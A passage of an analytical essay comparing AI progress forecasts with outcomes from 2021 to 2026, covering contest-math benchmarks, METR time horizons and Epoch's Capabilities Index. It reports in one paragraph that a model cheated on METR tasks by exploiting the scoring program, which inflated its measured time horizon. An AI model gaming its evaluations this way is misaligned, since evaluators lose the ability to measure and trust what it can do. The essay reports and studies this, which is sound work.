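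### Contest mathematics, 2021 to 2024

In August 2021, the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores on four benchmarks at the end of June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, which consists of contest problems with free-form answers, and MMLU, the multiple-choice exam on which Chinchilla beat Gopher. The other two tested video recognition and the recognition of images altered to fool the system. Between 60 and 70 people took part.

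| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Within the 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

If the intervals had been well calibrated and the four results independent, the chance of two or more misses would have been 5%. The results probably weren't independent, since better language models tend to score higher on both MATH and MMLU.

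On MATH, a trend line would have done slightly worse than the forecasters. The best score was about 7% when the benchmark came out in January 2021 and 6.9% that August, so the line was flat. Extending it gives a forecast 43 points too low, while the forecasters were 38 points too low. The benchmark's developers had found that accuracy rose very slowly with model size, and thought further progress would need better algorithms.

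The size of the miss was partly luck. The 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google language model trained on extra mathematical text, which Google announced on the same day the forecasts were for. If the forecasts had been for a day earlier, when the best score was still about 7%, the forecasters would have been almost six points too high and the flat line would have been almost exactly right.

Hypermind's software limited how wide an interval people could enter, and the prizes averaged only about $80 per person for each benchmark. But Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 for a forecast of 2026 MATH scores, made with software that had no such limit. The 2022 result was already around the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026. A reader suggested that forecasters should have looked at how quickly scores rise on other new benchmarks. On the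 language test LAMBADA, for example, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. The reader admitted that this was hindsight, but the LAMBADA figures were available in 2021.

Hypermind's median forecast for the best accuracy on the MATH dataset in June 2025 was 52%, with an interval of roughly 40% to 60%. Steinhardt had thought this forecast wildly optimistic. The best score passed the top of that interval two years early. It reached 94.8% by the end of 2024, according to the resolution of Barnett's (2021) question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*.

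The next round of forecasts was more accurate. In July 2022 Steinhardt recorded his own forecasts for June 2023, and *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt 2023) compared them with the results. The MATH result was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result was at the 66th percentile. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than Steinhardt. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but were again far too low on MMLU. Their median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had calculated that combining two existing models would already give 74.2%.

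This time, a straight line through the MATH scores of August 2021 and June 2022 would have given a forecast that was much too high, reaching 100% by June 2023. Steinhardt looked at overall trends, but he also listed possible sources of improvement and estimated how many points each might add. He forgot that larger models usually train on more data, but his forecast was still close.

The rules also affected the result. Another method scored about 10 points higher, but its training data broke the rules. In August 2023 a version of GPT-4 that could run computer code scored 84.3%, which didn't count because the rules banned calculators. Forecasts in the first round were systematically too low, but in the second, Steinhardt and Metaculus slightly overestimated the MATH score, so *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* is only partly right to summarise the whole experiment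 as systematic underestimation.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a larger tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters (generalists with strong forecasting records) and subject experts. FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The probabilities below are the ones participants gave to the outcomes that occurred, and they come from FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament*.

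| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts' 8.6% for Olympiad gold is close to the 8% Christiano gave in his bet with Yudkowsky. Superforecasters were more sceptical on every question. In the tournament's first stage, their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, only five points above Minerva's score. Steinhardt thinks this was because they had missed Minerva. They later raised their forecasts. The experts' final median was 80%.

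Over all 38 questions, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of all participants did not beat trend extrapolation either. This is limited support for trend lines, because the questions also covered weapons and energy, and many concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. On the AI benchmarks, a forecast of no change would have failed badly. Extending the jump of 2022 gives almost 100% on MATH for 2024, which was closer than the experts' 80% by the end of that year, though the same line had been 30 points too high in mid-2023.

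The participants underestimated progress on the AI benchmarks but overestimated it in two climate technologies. They expected green hydrogen to be cheaper in 2024 than anyone could make it, and their median forecasts for capturing carbon dioxide from the air were 32 to 60 times too high.

### The 2025 survey

Forecasts for 2025 were closer, and some were too high. *AI Digest*, a website about AI progress, collected them from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, as *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) describes. During that time OpenAI announced o3, a model that set records on several benchmarks. The results are in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*:

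| Benchmark | Best score after o3 | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result | 80% intervals that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
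| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

The intervals were about the right width. The OSWorld figure may be too favourable, because Epoch AI raised the result from 66.3% after publishing its analysis.

The median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect because two opposite errors offset each other. The median of forecasts made before o3, when the best score was 2%, was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median of those made afterwards was about 10% above it. The analyst who wrote Epoch AI's review had expected more than 50% and admits reading too much into o3. Extending a trend line would have overestimated the score by even more, because a rise from 2% to 24% in about a month, if continued, reaches 100% well before the end of 2025.

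Some respondents who explained their Cybench forecasts had not used existing trends. They thought the benchmark was hard, or expected companies to hide high scores that might attract scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, some forecast a score near 90% because they expected an S-shaped curve, with the benchmark saturating quickly once scores were rising steeply.

Epoch AI was puzzled that scores stopped at 81%, because it thought only 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty. OpenAI later audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, all ones that models often failed. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that at least 59.4% of those had tests that reject correct solutions, which is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved everything else would score 84%, so the forecasters may have been right about the trend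 but wrong about the highest score models could reach.

*AI Digest* had recruited the respondents mainly through its own followers, so they were not a typical group. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Surprisingly, they still underestimated revenue, forecasting a combined $16 billion a year for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI when the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but that explains only part of the gap. Many had assumed that revenue would at most triple, and tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

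### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters. In late 2025 it asked them to forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, four years ahead of the median forecast.

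This result comes from only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, according to a reader's comment. An exact 95% confidence interval for its underlying success rate runs from 12% to 62%, which just includes the forecast for 2026. The problems also change each quarter, so later models may score lower. But FRI asked for the best score, so it will resolve the question at 33% or more.

The four leading models had each solved one problem, so there was hardly a trend to extend. Together they had solved three different problems, or 20%. A single model that could solve all three would already have beaten the 14% forecast.

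In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked its panel to forecast the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate that any model would reach by the end of the year. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median forecast of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 hours for superforecasters, up from 1.5 hours on 20 April. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. A time horizon 10% longer than that would exceed the experts' median. The question stays open until the end of December.

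The experts' forecast implies a doubling time of about seven months, which is slower growth than the recent trend. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) put the recent doubling time for the same measure at 4.2 months, which would give six hours by the end of the year. Planned Obsolescence's forecast of the 50% time horizon was also too cautious. It was made in mid-January for the whole year, but already looked too low by early March (*Hurtling through 2026*, 2026).

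### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, is the best-documented recent forecast that was too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote it, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a year of predicted progress took about 18 months. Weighting every prediction equally gives 75% for 2025 alone. By July 2026, they had raised their estimate from 65% to about 75% in a preliminary analysis.

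Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with actual progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18. Todd is not a neutral judge, since he had argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, but he says his own forecasts were also too slow. His figures for what a "continuation of trend" would bring by the end of 2026 were too low, so forecasts based on trend lines can also underestimate progress.

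### Scores with a floor and a ceiling

A percentage score cannot follow a straight line for long. On a hard new benchmark, scores start near zero and may not show early progress, as in the example of the 30-step task. They also stop showing progress near 100%, or near a lower ceiling if some problems are faulty. Forecasters do not always take these limits into account. In the 2025 survey, some respondents forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, roughly the highest possible score.

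Companies also work towards particular benchmarks. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic often puts SWE-bench Verified first when it announces a model, and that some people's job is to raise the score. A jump may depend on when a company decides to work on the skill being tested. Google deliberately trained Minerva for mathematics, and earlier MATH scores could not have shown that Google was about to publish it.

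The usual remedy for a bounded score is the logistic curve, a symmetrical S-shape:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *m*)))

Here *t* is time, *m* is the date at which the score reaches 50%, and *k* sets the steepness. The odds of success, score / (1 − score), then grow by a constant factor each month, so their logarithm follows a straight line. With the ceiling fixed at 100%, two scores are enough to determine the curve. Fitting it to early results and checking the next one gives a simple test:

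| Benchmark and date predicted | Two earlier scores | Straight line | Logistic curve | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2023 | 6.9% (August 2021), 50.3% (June 2022) | 100% | 95% | 69.6% |
| MATH, end of 2024 | 50.3% (June 2022), 69.6% (June 2023) | 99% | 89% | 94.8% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 2% and 24% (late 2024) | 100% | Almost 100% | 40.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3, 3 September 2026 | 0.5% (March 2026), 30.2% (July 2026) | 40% | 66% | 62.7% |

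The last row shows the logistic curve's best result. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), which runs the benchmark, reports the scores in *ARC-AGI-3*, *Claude Opus 5* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A curve fitted in late July, when Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, would have predicted GPT-6 Astra's score six weeks later to within a few percentage points. The odds grew 86-fold between March and July and kept growing at nearly the same rate afterwards.

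In March, however, nobody could have drawn the curve, because there was only one score. The July test would also not have shown how badly the same method had failed on MATH and FrontierMath. Both failures came after a single model made a sudden jump, which the curve treated as the normal pace, just as a training-compute line drawn from AlphaGo Zero does. On ARC-AGI-3, progress happened to continue at that pace with the next model. A curve of this kind can be fitted exactly to any two points, so the fit cannot distinguish this case from the two failures.

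Even the ARC-AGI-3 result depends on how the test is run. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software, which the foundation uses to compare models. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's methods for managing the model's context. A forecast of "the best score" would have been about right or more than 30 points too low, depending on which score counted.

Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a separate set of research-level problems, went from very low to nearly perfect even faster than on most benchmarks. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports a best score of about 5% at the benchmark's launch in July 2025 and 97.6% for Astra in September 2026. One early score is not enough to fit a logistic curve, but a forecaster could have borrowed a growth rate from the main FrontierMath set, where the odds of a correct answer at most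 roughly tripled during 2025. At that rate, the Tier 4 score would have risen from 5% to 16% in 14 months. The odds on Tier 4 actually rose about 770-fold, doubling about every six weeks.

The two Tier 4 scores are not strictly comparable. The first is for 50 problems, while Astra's is for a corrected set of 43 that Epoch AI released in June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Wrong answers in the original key could have made early models look weaker. The starting point was uncertain anyway, because 5% of 50 is only two or three problems. One extra correct answer would have raised the odds by about half, and a score of zero could not go on a logistic curve.

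### A line published in advance

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which tests how well AI systems predict real events. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) extended the benchmark's scores in a straight line and estimated that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

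By July 2026, an FRI analysis suggested that AI systems had matched top human forecasters, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. That was a few months earlier than predicted and well inside the forecast interval, but the interval was two years wide, so the result was likely to fall within it if progress continued at all.

Specialised systems, which add tools and data to language models, achieved this parity. Harford's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يستطيع توقّع المستقبل.. فهل نتركه يفعل ذلك؟* gives ForecastBench scores of 68.8 for the best specialised system, 68.9 for superforecasters, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for language models without special adaptation. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that general-purpose models are about six months behind the specialised ones and will match top humans by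 the end of 2026. If only general-purpose models count, the forecast is still unresolved.

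## Task length and Epoch's index: two trend lines in current use

People now extrapolate two newer measures that, unlike percentage scores, have no fixed ceiling. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, at which a model succeeds half the time. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, which can keep rising as harder benchmarks come out. *Against the METR graph*, a critique published by Transformer, quotes the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, calling METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs."

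### How METR estimates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and computer security. The shortest, such as choosing which of four files probably contains a password, take a person a few seconds. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour, and the longest tasks take around 30 hours. Professionals with about five years' experience attempted most of the tasks, and the researchers defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. They estimated the lengths of 21 tasks themselves.

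Each model then tries every task about eight times. A logistic curve relates its chance of success to the length of the task, *t*:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

Here *β* sets the steepness and *h* is the time horizon, because the formula gives 50% when *t* equals *h*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes at 50% success and about 15 minutes at 80%. Those figures imply a *β* of about 1, so its odds of success were roughly *h* divided by *t*. It should complete a five-minute task 92% of the time, a four-hour task 20% of the time and an eight-hour task 11% of the time.

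A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and models usually finish several times faster. A model's chance of success varies among tasks of that length rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

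Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against each model's release date. From 2019 to early 2025, the horizon doubled every 212 days, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days.

The researchers at first had only nine models, from 2023 and 2024, which gave a doubling time of about six months with very wide error bars. The 2024 models alone gave about three months. The researchers decided that neither estimate was a sound basis for extrapolation, so they wrote 66 very short tasks on which they could also measure GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. When they extended the line from 2023 onward backwards, it fit these older models well. This was a fairly good out-of-sample test in reverse, because they wrote the short tasks before seeing any model attempt them, but it involved only three models.

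### The March 2025 forecast

Kwa and colleagues extended the line to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. Their 80% interval for the first model to reach that horizon ran from late 2028 to early 2031. They also said that growth might have sped up in 2024. The 2024 models implied a doubling time of 104 days. If that faster trend continued, there was an even chance that the milestone would come in 2027 or early 2028. They had much less confidence in this trend, which rested on six models.

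Later models allow a test of both rates. The table starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, which METR now estimates at 60 minutes. It also includes the 89-day doubling time that METR calculated in January 2026. Brackets show METR's 95% intervals where it published them with the estimate.

| Model | 212-day doubling | 104-day doubling | 89-day doubling | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
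| o3, April 2025 | 1.2 hours | 1.4 hours | 1.5 hours | 2.0 hours (1.2–3.4) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 1.7 hours | 3.0 hours | 3.6 hours | 3.6 hours (2.0–8.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 2.4 hours | 6.2 hours | 8.4 hours | 5.3 hours (2.8–12.2) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 3.1 hours | 10 hours | 15 hours | about 12 hours |

After a year, the long-run line was too low by a factor of about four. Even the fastest doubling time in its 95% interval, 171 days, predicts a task length of only 4.1 hours for Opus 4.6. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet also understates the line's error, because that model was already above the line.

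The 104-day rate did far better, and it was available in March 2025. The 89-day rate did about as well on Opus 4.6, but METR had fitted it to the first three models in the table, so only the last row tests it, and only over a few weeks. The most accurate real forecast therefore came from the 104-day rate, which Kwa and colleagues trusted least. Their caution was still reasonable, because six models can easily produce a steep slope by chance, as AlphaGo Zero and the other large systems of 2016 and 2017 did for training compute.

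The interval for one-month tasks now looks too late. Going from 12 hours to 167 hours takes 3.8 more doublings. At one doubling every 212 days, that would happen in April 2028, several months before the interval begins, so the original forecast would come true only if growth fell below its long-run rate. Kwa and colleagues had warned that real forecasts would have larger errors than their interval allowed for, because it covered uncertainty about the past trend but not changes in the growth rate.

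### Start years, tasks and cheating

In January 2026 METR (2026) released a new version of its measurements, with 228 tasks instead of 170. It published doubling times for three starting years. The last column uses them to extrapolate from Opus 4.6:

| First models included | Doubling time | Growth per year | One-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 197 days | 3.6-fold | February 2028 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | June 2027 |
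| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | January 2027 |

The dates are only 13 months apart because the milestone is now fairly close. Over five years, the same rates give growth of 600-fold, 16,000-fold and 1.6 million-fold.

The choice of tasks also changed the slope. For models since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days with the old tasks and 131 with the new ones. The 95% interval for the old figure, 129 to 211 days, only just includes the new one. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks are better, but says it had no rigid criteria for choosing them and probably drew them from a slightly different range of difficulty.

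In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in regularization, a penalty that keeps fitted curves from becoming extreme. The correction lowered estimates for recent models by up to 20%, which is a third of a doubling, or about four weeks of progress at the fastest rate.

Errors in the level of the line usually matter less than errors in its slope. Kwa and colleagues illustrated this with OpenAI's o1, whose horizon of 39 minutes was about eight doublings short of a month. If its true horizon were half as long, the projected date for reaching one month would be 0.6 years later, but if the doubling time were twice as long, the date would be 4.8 years later.

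By mid-2026, though, even the level had become uncertain. METR's estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task. METR looks for such attempts with software and human reviewers, but somebody still has to decide how to count them. The highest estimate is at least 25 times the lowest, a difference of about 4.6 doublings, or a year and a half of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

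METR was also running out of long tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. If a model's horizon were estimated from those five alone, and its odds of success fell in proportion to task length, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did, solving three of them instead of two would multiply the estimate by 2.25. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The lengths of the long tasks are also mostly estimates, because people had completed only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more under timed conditions.

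### Human time as a scale

The trend also assumes that each tenfold increase in the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this by fitting a flexible curve between human time and difficulty for AI, using METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and rose in nearly a straight line elsewhere. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

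METR puts GPT-4's horizon at about 3.5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's at 60, so the models released between them crossed the flat stretch. That might explain the acceleration in 2024, but not the fast growth since. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled every 97 days, over a range where Fithian found that each doubling represents a real increase in difficulty. If anything, his result makes progress since early 2025 look more impressive relative to 2024.

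Human completion times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend to allow for failed human attempts, tasks with few attempts and tasks that nobody completed. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but including failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

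A constant error of this kind does not affect the slope, but one that grows with task length does. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the horizons of recent models would be too low. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

### Becker's straight lines and his doubts

In *Straight lines on graphs*, Joel Becker, one of Kwa's co-authors, describes trust in trend lines as an intuition that people acquire when they notice that the lines predict the future better than their own guesses. He also expects AI to progress about equally fast in different fields, even when it is much better in one than in another. He starts by assuming that less impressive abilities, such as writing and judgment about research, also double every three to seven months.

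Some of the support for this comes from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which applied a version of the method to areas such as self-driving and using a computer through its screen. The horizons differed greatly but grew at similar rates, which Becker found striking. But the data for many of these areas are less reliable than METR's own.

He is more sceptical about the acceleration of 2024, which many people attribute to reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts). He suggests three other causes:

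- AI companies increasingly train models on tasks like METR's, because both need tasks that a computer can score cheaply. The measured progress would then be real but would cover a shrinking share of all work.
- METR's harder tasks may suit AI. In RE-Bench, for instance, a model can run the scoring program repeatedly as it works.
- The acceleration may be luck, given the small number of independent data points.

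As Becker expected, luck becomes less plausible with more data, and the growth up to Opus 4.6 is strong evidence against it. The other two explanations could still be right, because each would make the line on METR's chart steeper, just as a general acceleration would. Results on other kinds of task are needed to tell them apart from a general acceleration.

On 20 November 2026 METR published an update with some results of this kind, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure." According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgment. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially.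 But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

This supports Becker's suspicion that the chart covers only a favourable part of work, but it does not show that judgment is improving more slowly. A model can be far behind on one kind of task and still be improving at the usual pace, and progress below the threshold does not change a success rate of zero.

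### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* provides data closer to ordinary work. It reports how often the company's agents completed research tasks on their own in March and October 2026, for two ranges of task length. Fitting a logistic curve like METR's to each month's two success rates gives rough time horizons. This calculation assigns tasks the geometric midpoint of their range, 2.8 or 5.7 hours.

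| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

By this estimate, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, somewhat more slowly than METR's recent trend but faster than its long-run trend. The 80% horizon hardly changed, but that estimate is less certain because it extends the curve to tasks much shorter than those used to fit it.

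In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses the 80% level to argue that METR's chart misleads people about both current AI and how fast it is improving. After adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, he puts the 80% horizon at 16 minutes for OpenAI and about nine minutes for Google. Extrapolating METR's trend gives figures 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated trend implied.

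Naam's point about speed depends on the success rate he chose. In METR's original data the choice made almost no difference, because the 80% horizon doubled every 213 days and the 50% horizon every 212. For OpenAI's models, the gap between the two horizons seems to have doubled, from a factor of four to a factor of eight. Agents got much better at long tasks but remained unreliable on short ones. The faster trend is more relevant to someone who can check an agent's work and try again, and Naam's to someone who has to rely on the first answer.

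The difference in level may partly reflect whose work was timed. Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own software repairs to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times longer than the software's maintainers. METR's task lengths come from similar contractors, who lack a regular employee's background knowledge. This could explain why OpenAI's 2.2 hours is about a seventh of Mythos's minimum of 16 hours, but Naam's 33-fold and 41-fold gaps at 80% success are too large to explain this way.

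Neither OpenAI horizon is a clean measure of model progress, because researchers choose what to give the agents. OpenAI warns that the mix of tasks may have changed as the models improved, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. If people began to hand over harder work, the true improvement was larger than measured. The kind of work also matters a great deal, since agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models.

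### Epoch's Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index, which grew out of the combined score developed by Ho and colleagues, uses a curve like METR's but needs no human times. Every model has a capability *C*, and every benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a steepness *α*:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI chooses the capability and difficulty values that best reproduce all known scores. This allows a 2023 model and a 2026 model to be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as a chain of other models and benchmarks connects them. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. As with Elo ratings, each additional point multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor.

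Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found a breakpoint in its index's trend in April 2024. The best score rose by about 15 points a year after that, roughly 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. Nobody had proposed April 2024 as a breakpoint beforehand, so the better fit from adding one there was, by itself, weak evidence that progress had sped up.

The models of 2026 provide a proper test. The best score was 154.7 in December 2025 and 167 in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra:

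| Rate from December 2025 | Score expected in September 2026 | Difference from 167 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 points a year (before the breakpoint) | 160.5 | 6.5 too low |
| 15 points a year (after the breakpoint) | 165.6 | 1.4 too low |

The actual rate was about 17 points a year. Epoch AI re-estimates all scores when it adds data, which can move them by up to a point, so the rate could be anywhere from 15 to 18. Across that range, the faster trend has continued so far, and a return to the old one would have been obvious. Nine months is a short test, but this trend has done better than the 2018 compute trend, which had already stopped when OpenAI published it.

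The same numbers are too noisy to show another acceleration. The index rose at only 11 or 12 points a year from o1 (about 142, in December 2024) to GPT-5 eight months later, then at about 16 a year from GPT-5 to Astra. Someone checking in August 2025 might have concluded that progress was slowing. Epoch AI's more recent estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024, and the Russian report gives 16.4 a year since August 2025 for OpenAI's internal version of the index. The difference between those two rates is small enough that the choice of start date could explain it.

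The index also helps estimate progress that METR has too few long tasks to measure. According to Naam, about five points on the index corresponded to one doubling of the 80% time horizon among the models METR had measured. At that rate, 8 points a year is a doubling every seven and a half months and 15 points a year is a doubling every four months, which are close to METR's doubling times before and after the 2024 acceleration. The two measures therefore seem to show the same change. Epoch's index kept rising at the faster rate, which suggests that METR's horizons would have kept growing quickly too if METR could have measured them.

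However, both trend lines come from tests of the same models, mostly on work that a computer can score, so they are not independent evidence and Becker's doubts apply to both. In Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two at the top of its index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

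### A steeper line at Anthropic

Evidence of a new breakpoint appeared in November 2026. METR had spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes one of the main pieces of evidence, a chart of test scores for every model the company had built, including three it had not released. The line becomes about twice as steep around October 2025.

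Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that progress since then was 1.9 times as fast as before on Anthropic's own capability index (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR estimated that progress overall had sped up by a factor of about two, possibly anywhere from 1.3 to 3. It thought that about 80% of the acceleration came from using AI in research, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

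METR cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed from the published report most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Outsiders can therefore check the estimate much less thoroughly than METR's time horizons.

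The results depend heavily on which models are included. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone are compatible with a single jump at Mythos and no other change in the rate. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from 1.7 to 1.9.

Progress in the best public models, taken together, did not speed up this much. If Epoch AI's index had risen 1.9 times as fast from December 2025 as it had before, it would have reached about 175 by September 2026, eight points above Astra's score. Naam suggests that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. Unreleased models at several companies could still be further ahead of public models than they used to be, in which case the index will reflect this late.

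In 2025, Kwa and colleagues predicted something like METR's explanation. They expected substantial automation of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours, and thought this would speed up later progress. The timing fits only roughly, since the line at Anthropic steepened when the best measured horizons were still a few hours. But they gave a cause in advance, which a fitted breakpoint does not provide.

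### Cyber tasks and revised slopes

The UK AI Security Institute has revised a similar trend, for the length of computer-security tasks that models can complete. It first estimated that this length doubled every eight months, which implies 2.8-fold growth a year. It later lowered its estimate to 4.7 months, which implies 5.9-fold growth, and by May 2026 newer models had exceeded that trend too.

METR's long-run line was also too low. A line fitted to a whole series gives equal weight to old and new growth, so it falls behind when growth speeds up. Fitting only the latest data reduces this lag but makes the slope more sensitive to a few models. Using only recent data would have worked well for forecasting task length in March 2025 but very badly for training compute in 2018.

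### AI 2027

The scenario *AI 2027* went further and assumed that the doublings themselves would come faster and faster. There is an argument for such a curve. Kwa and colleagues point out that an AI able to do everything a human expert can, however long it takes, would have an infinite time horizon. No exponential ever gets there. If the first doubling takes four months and each one after it takes 10% less time, the total is

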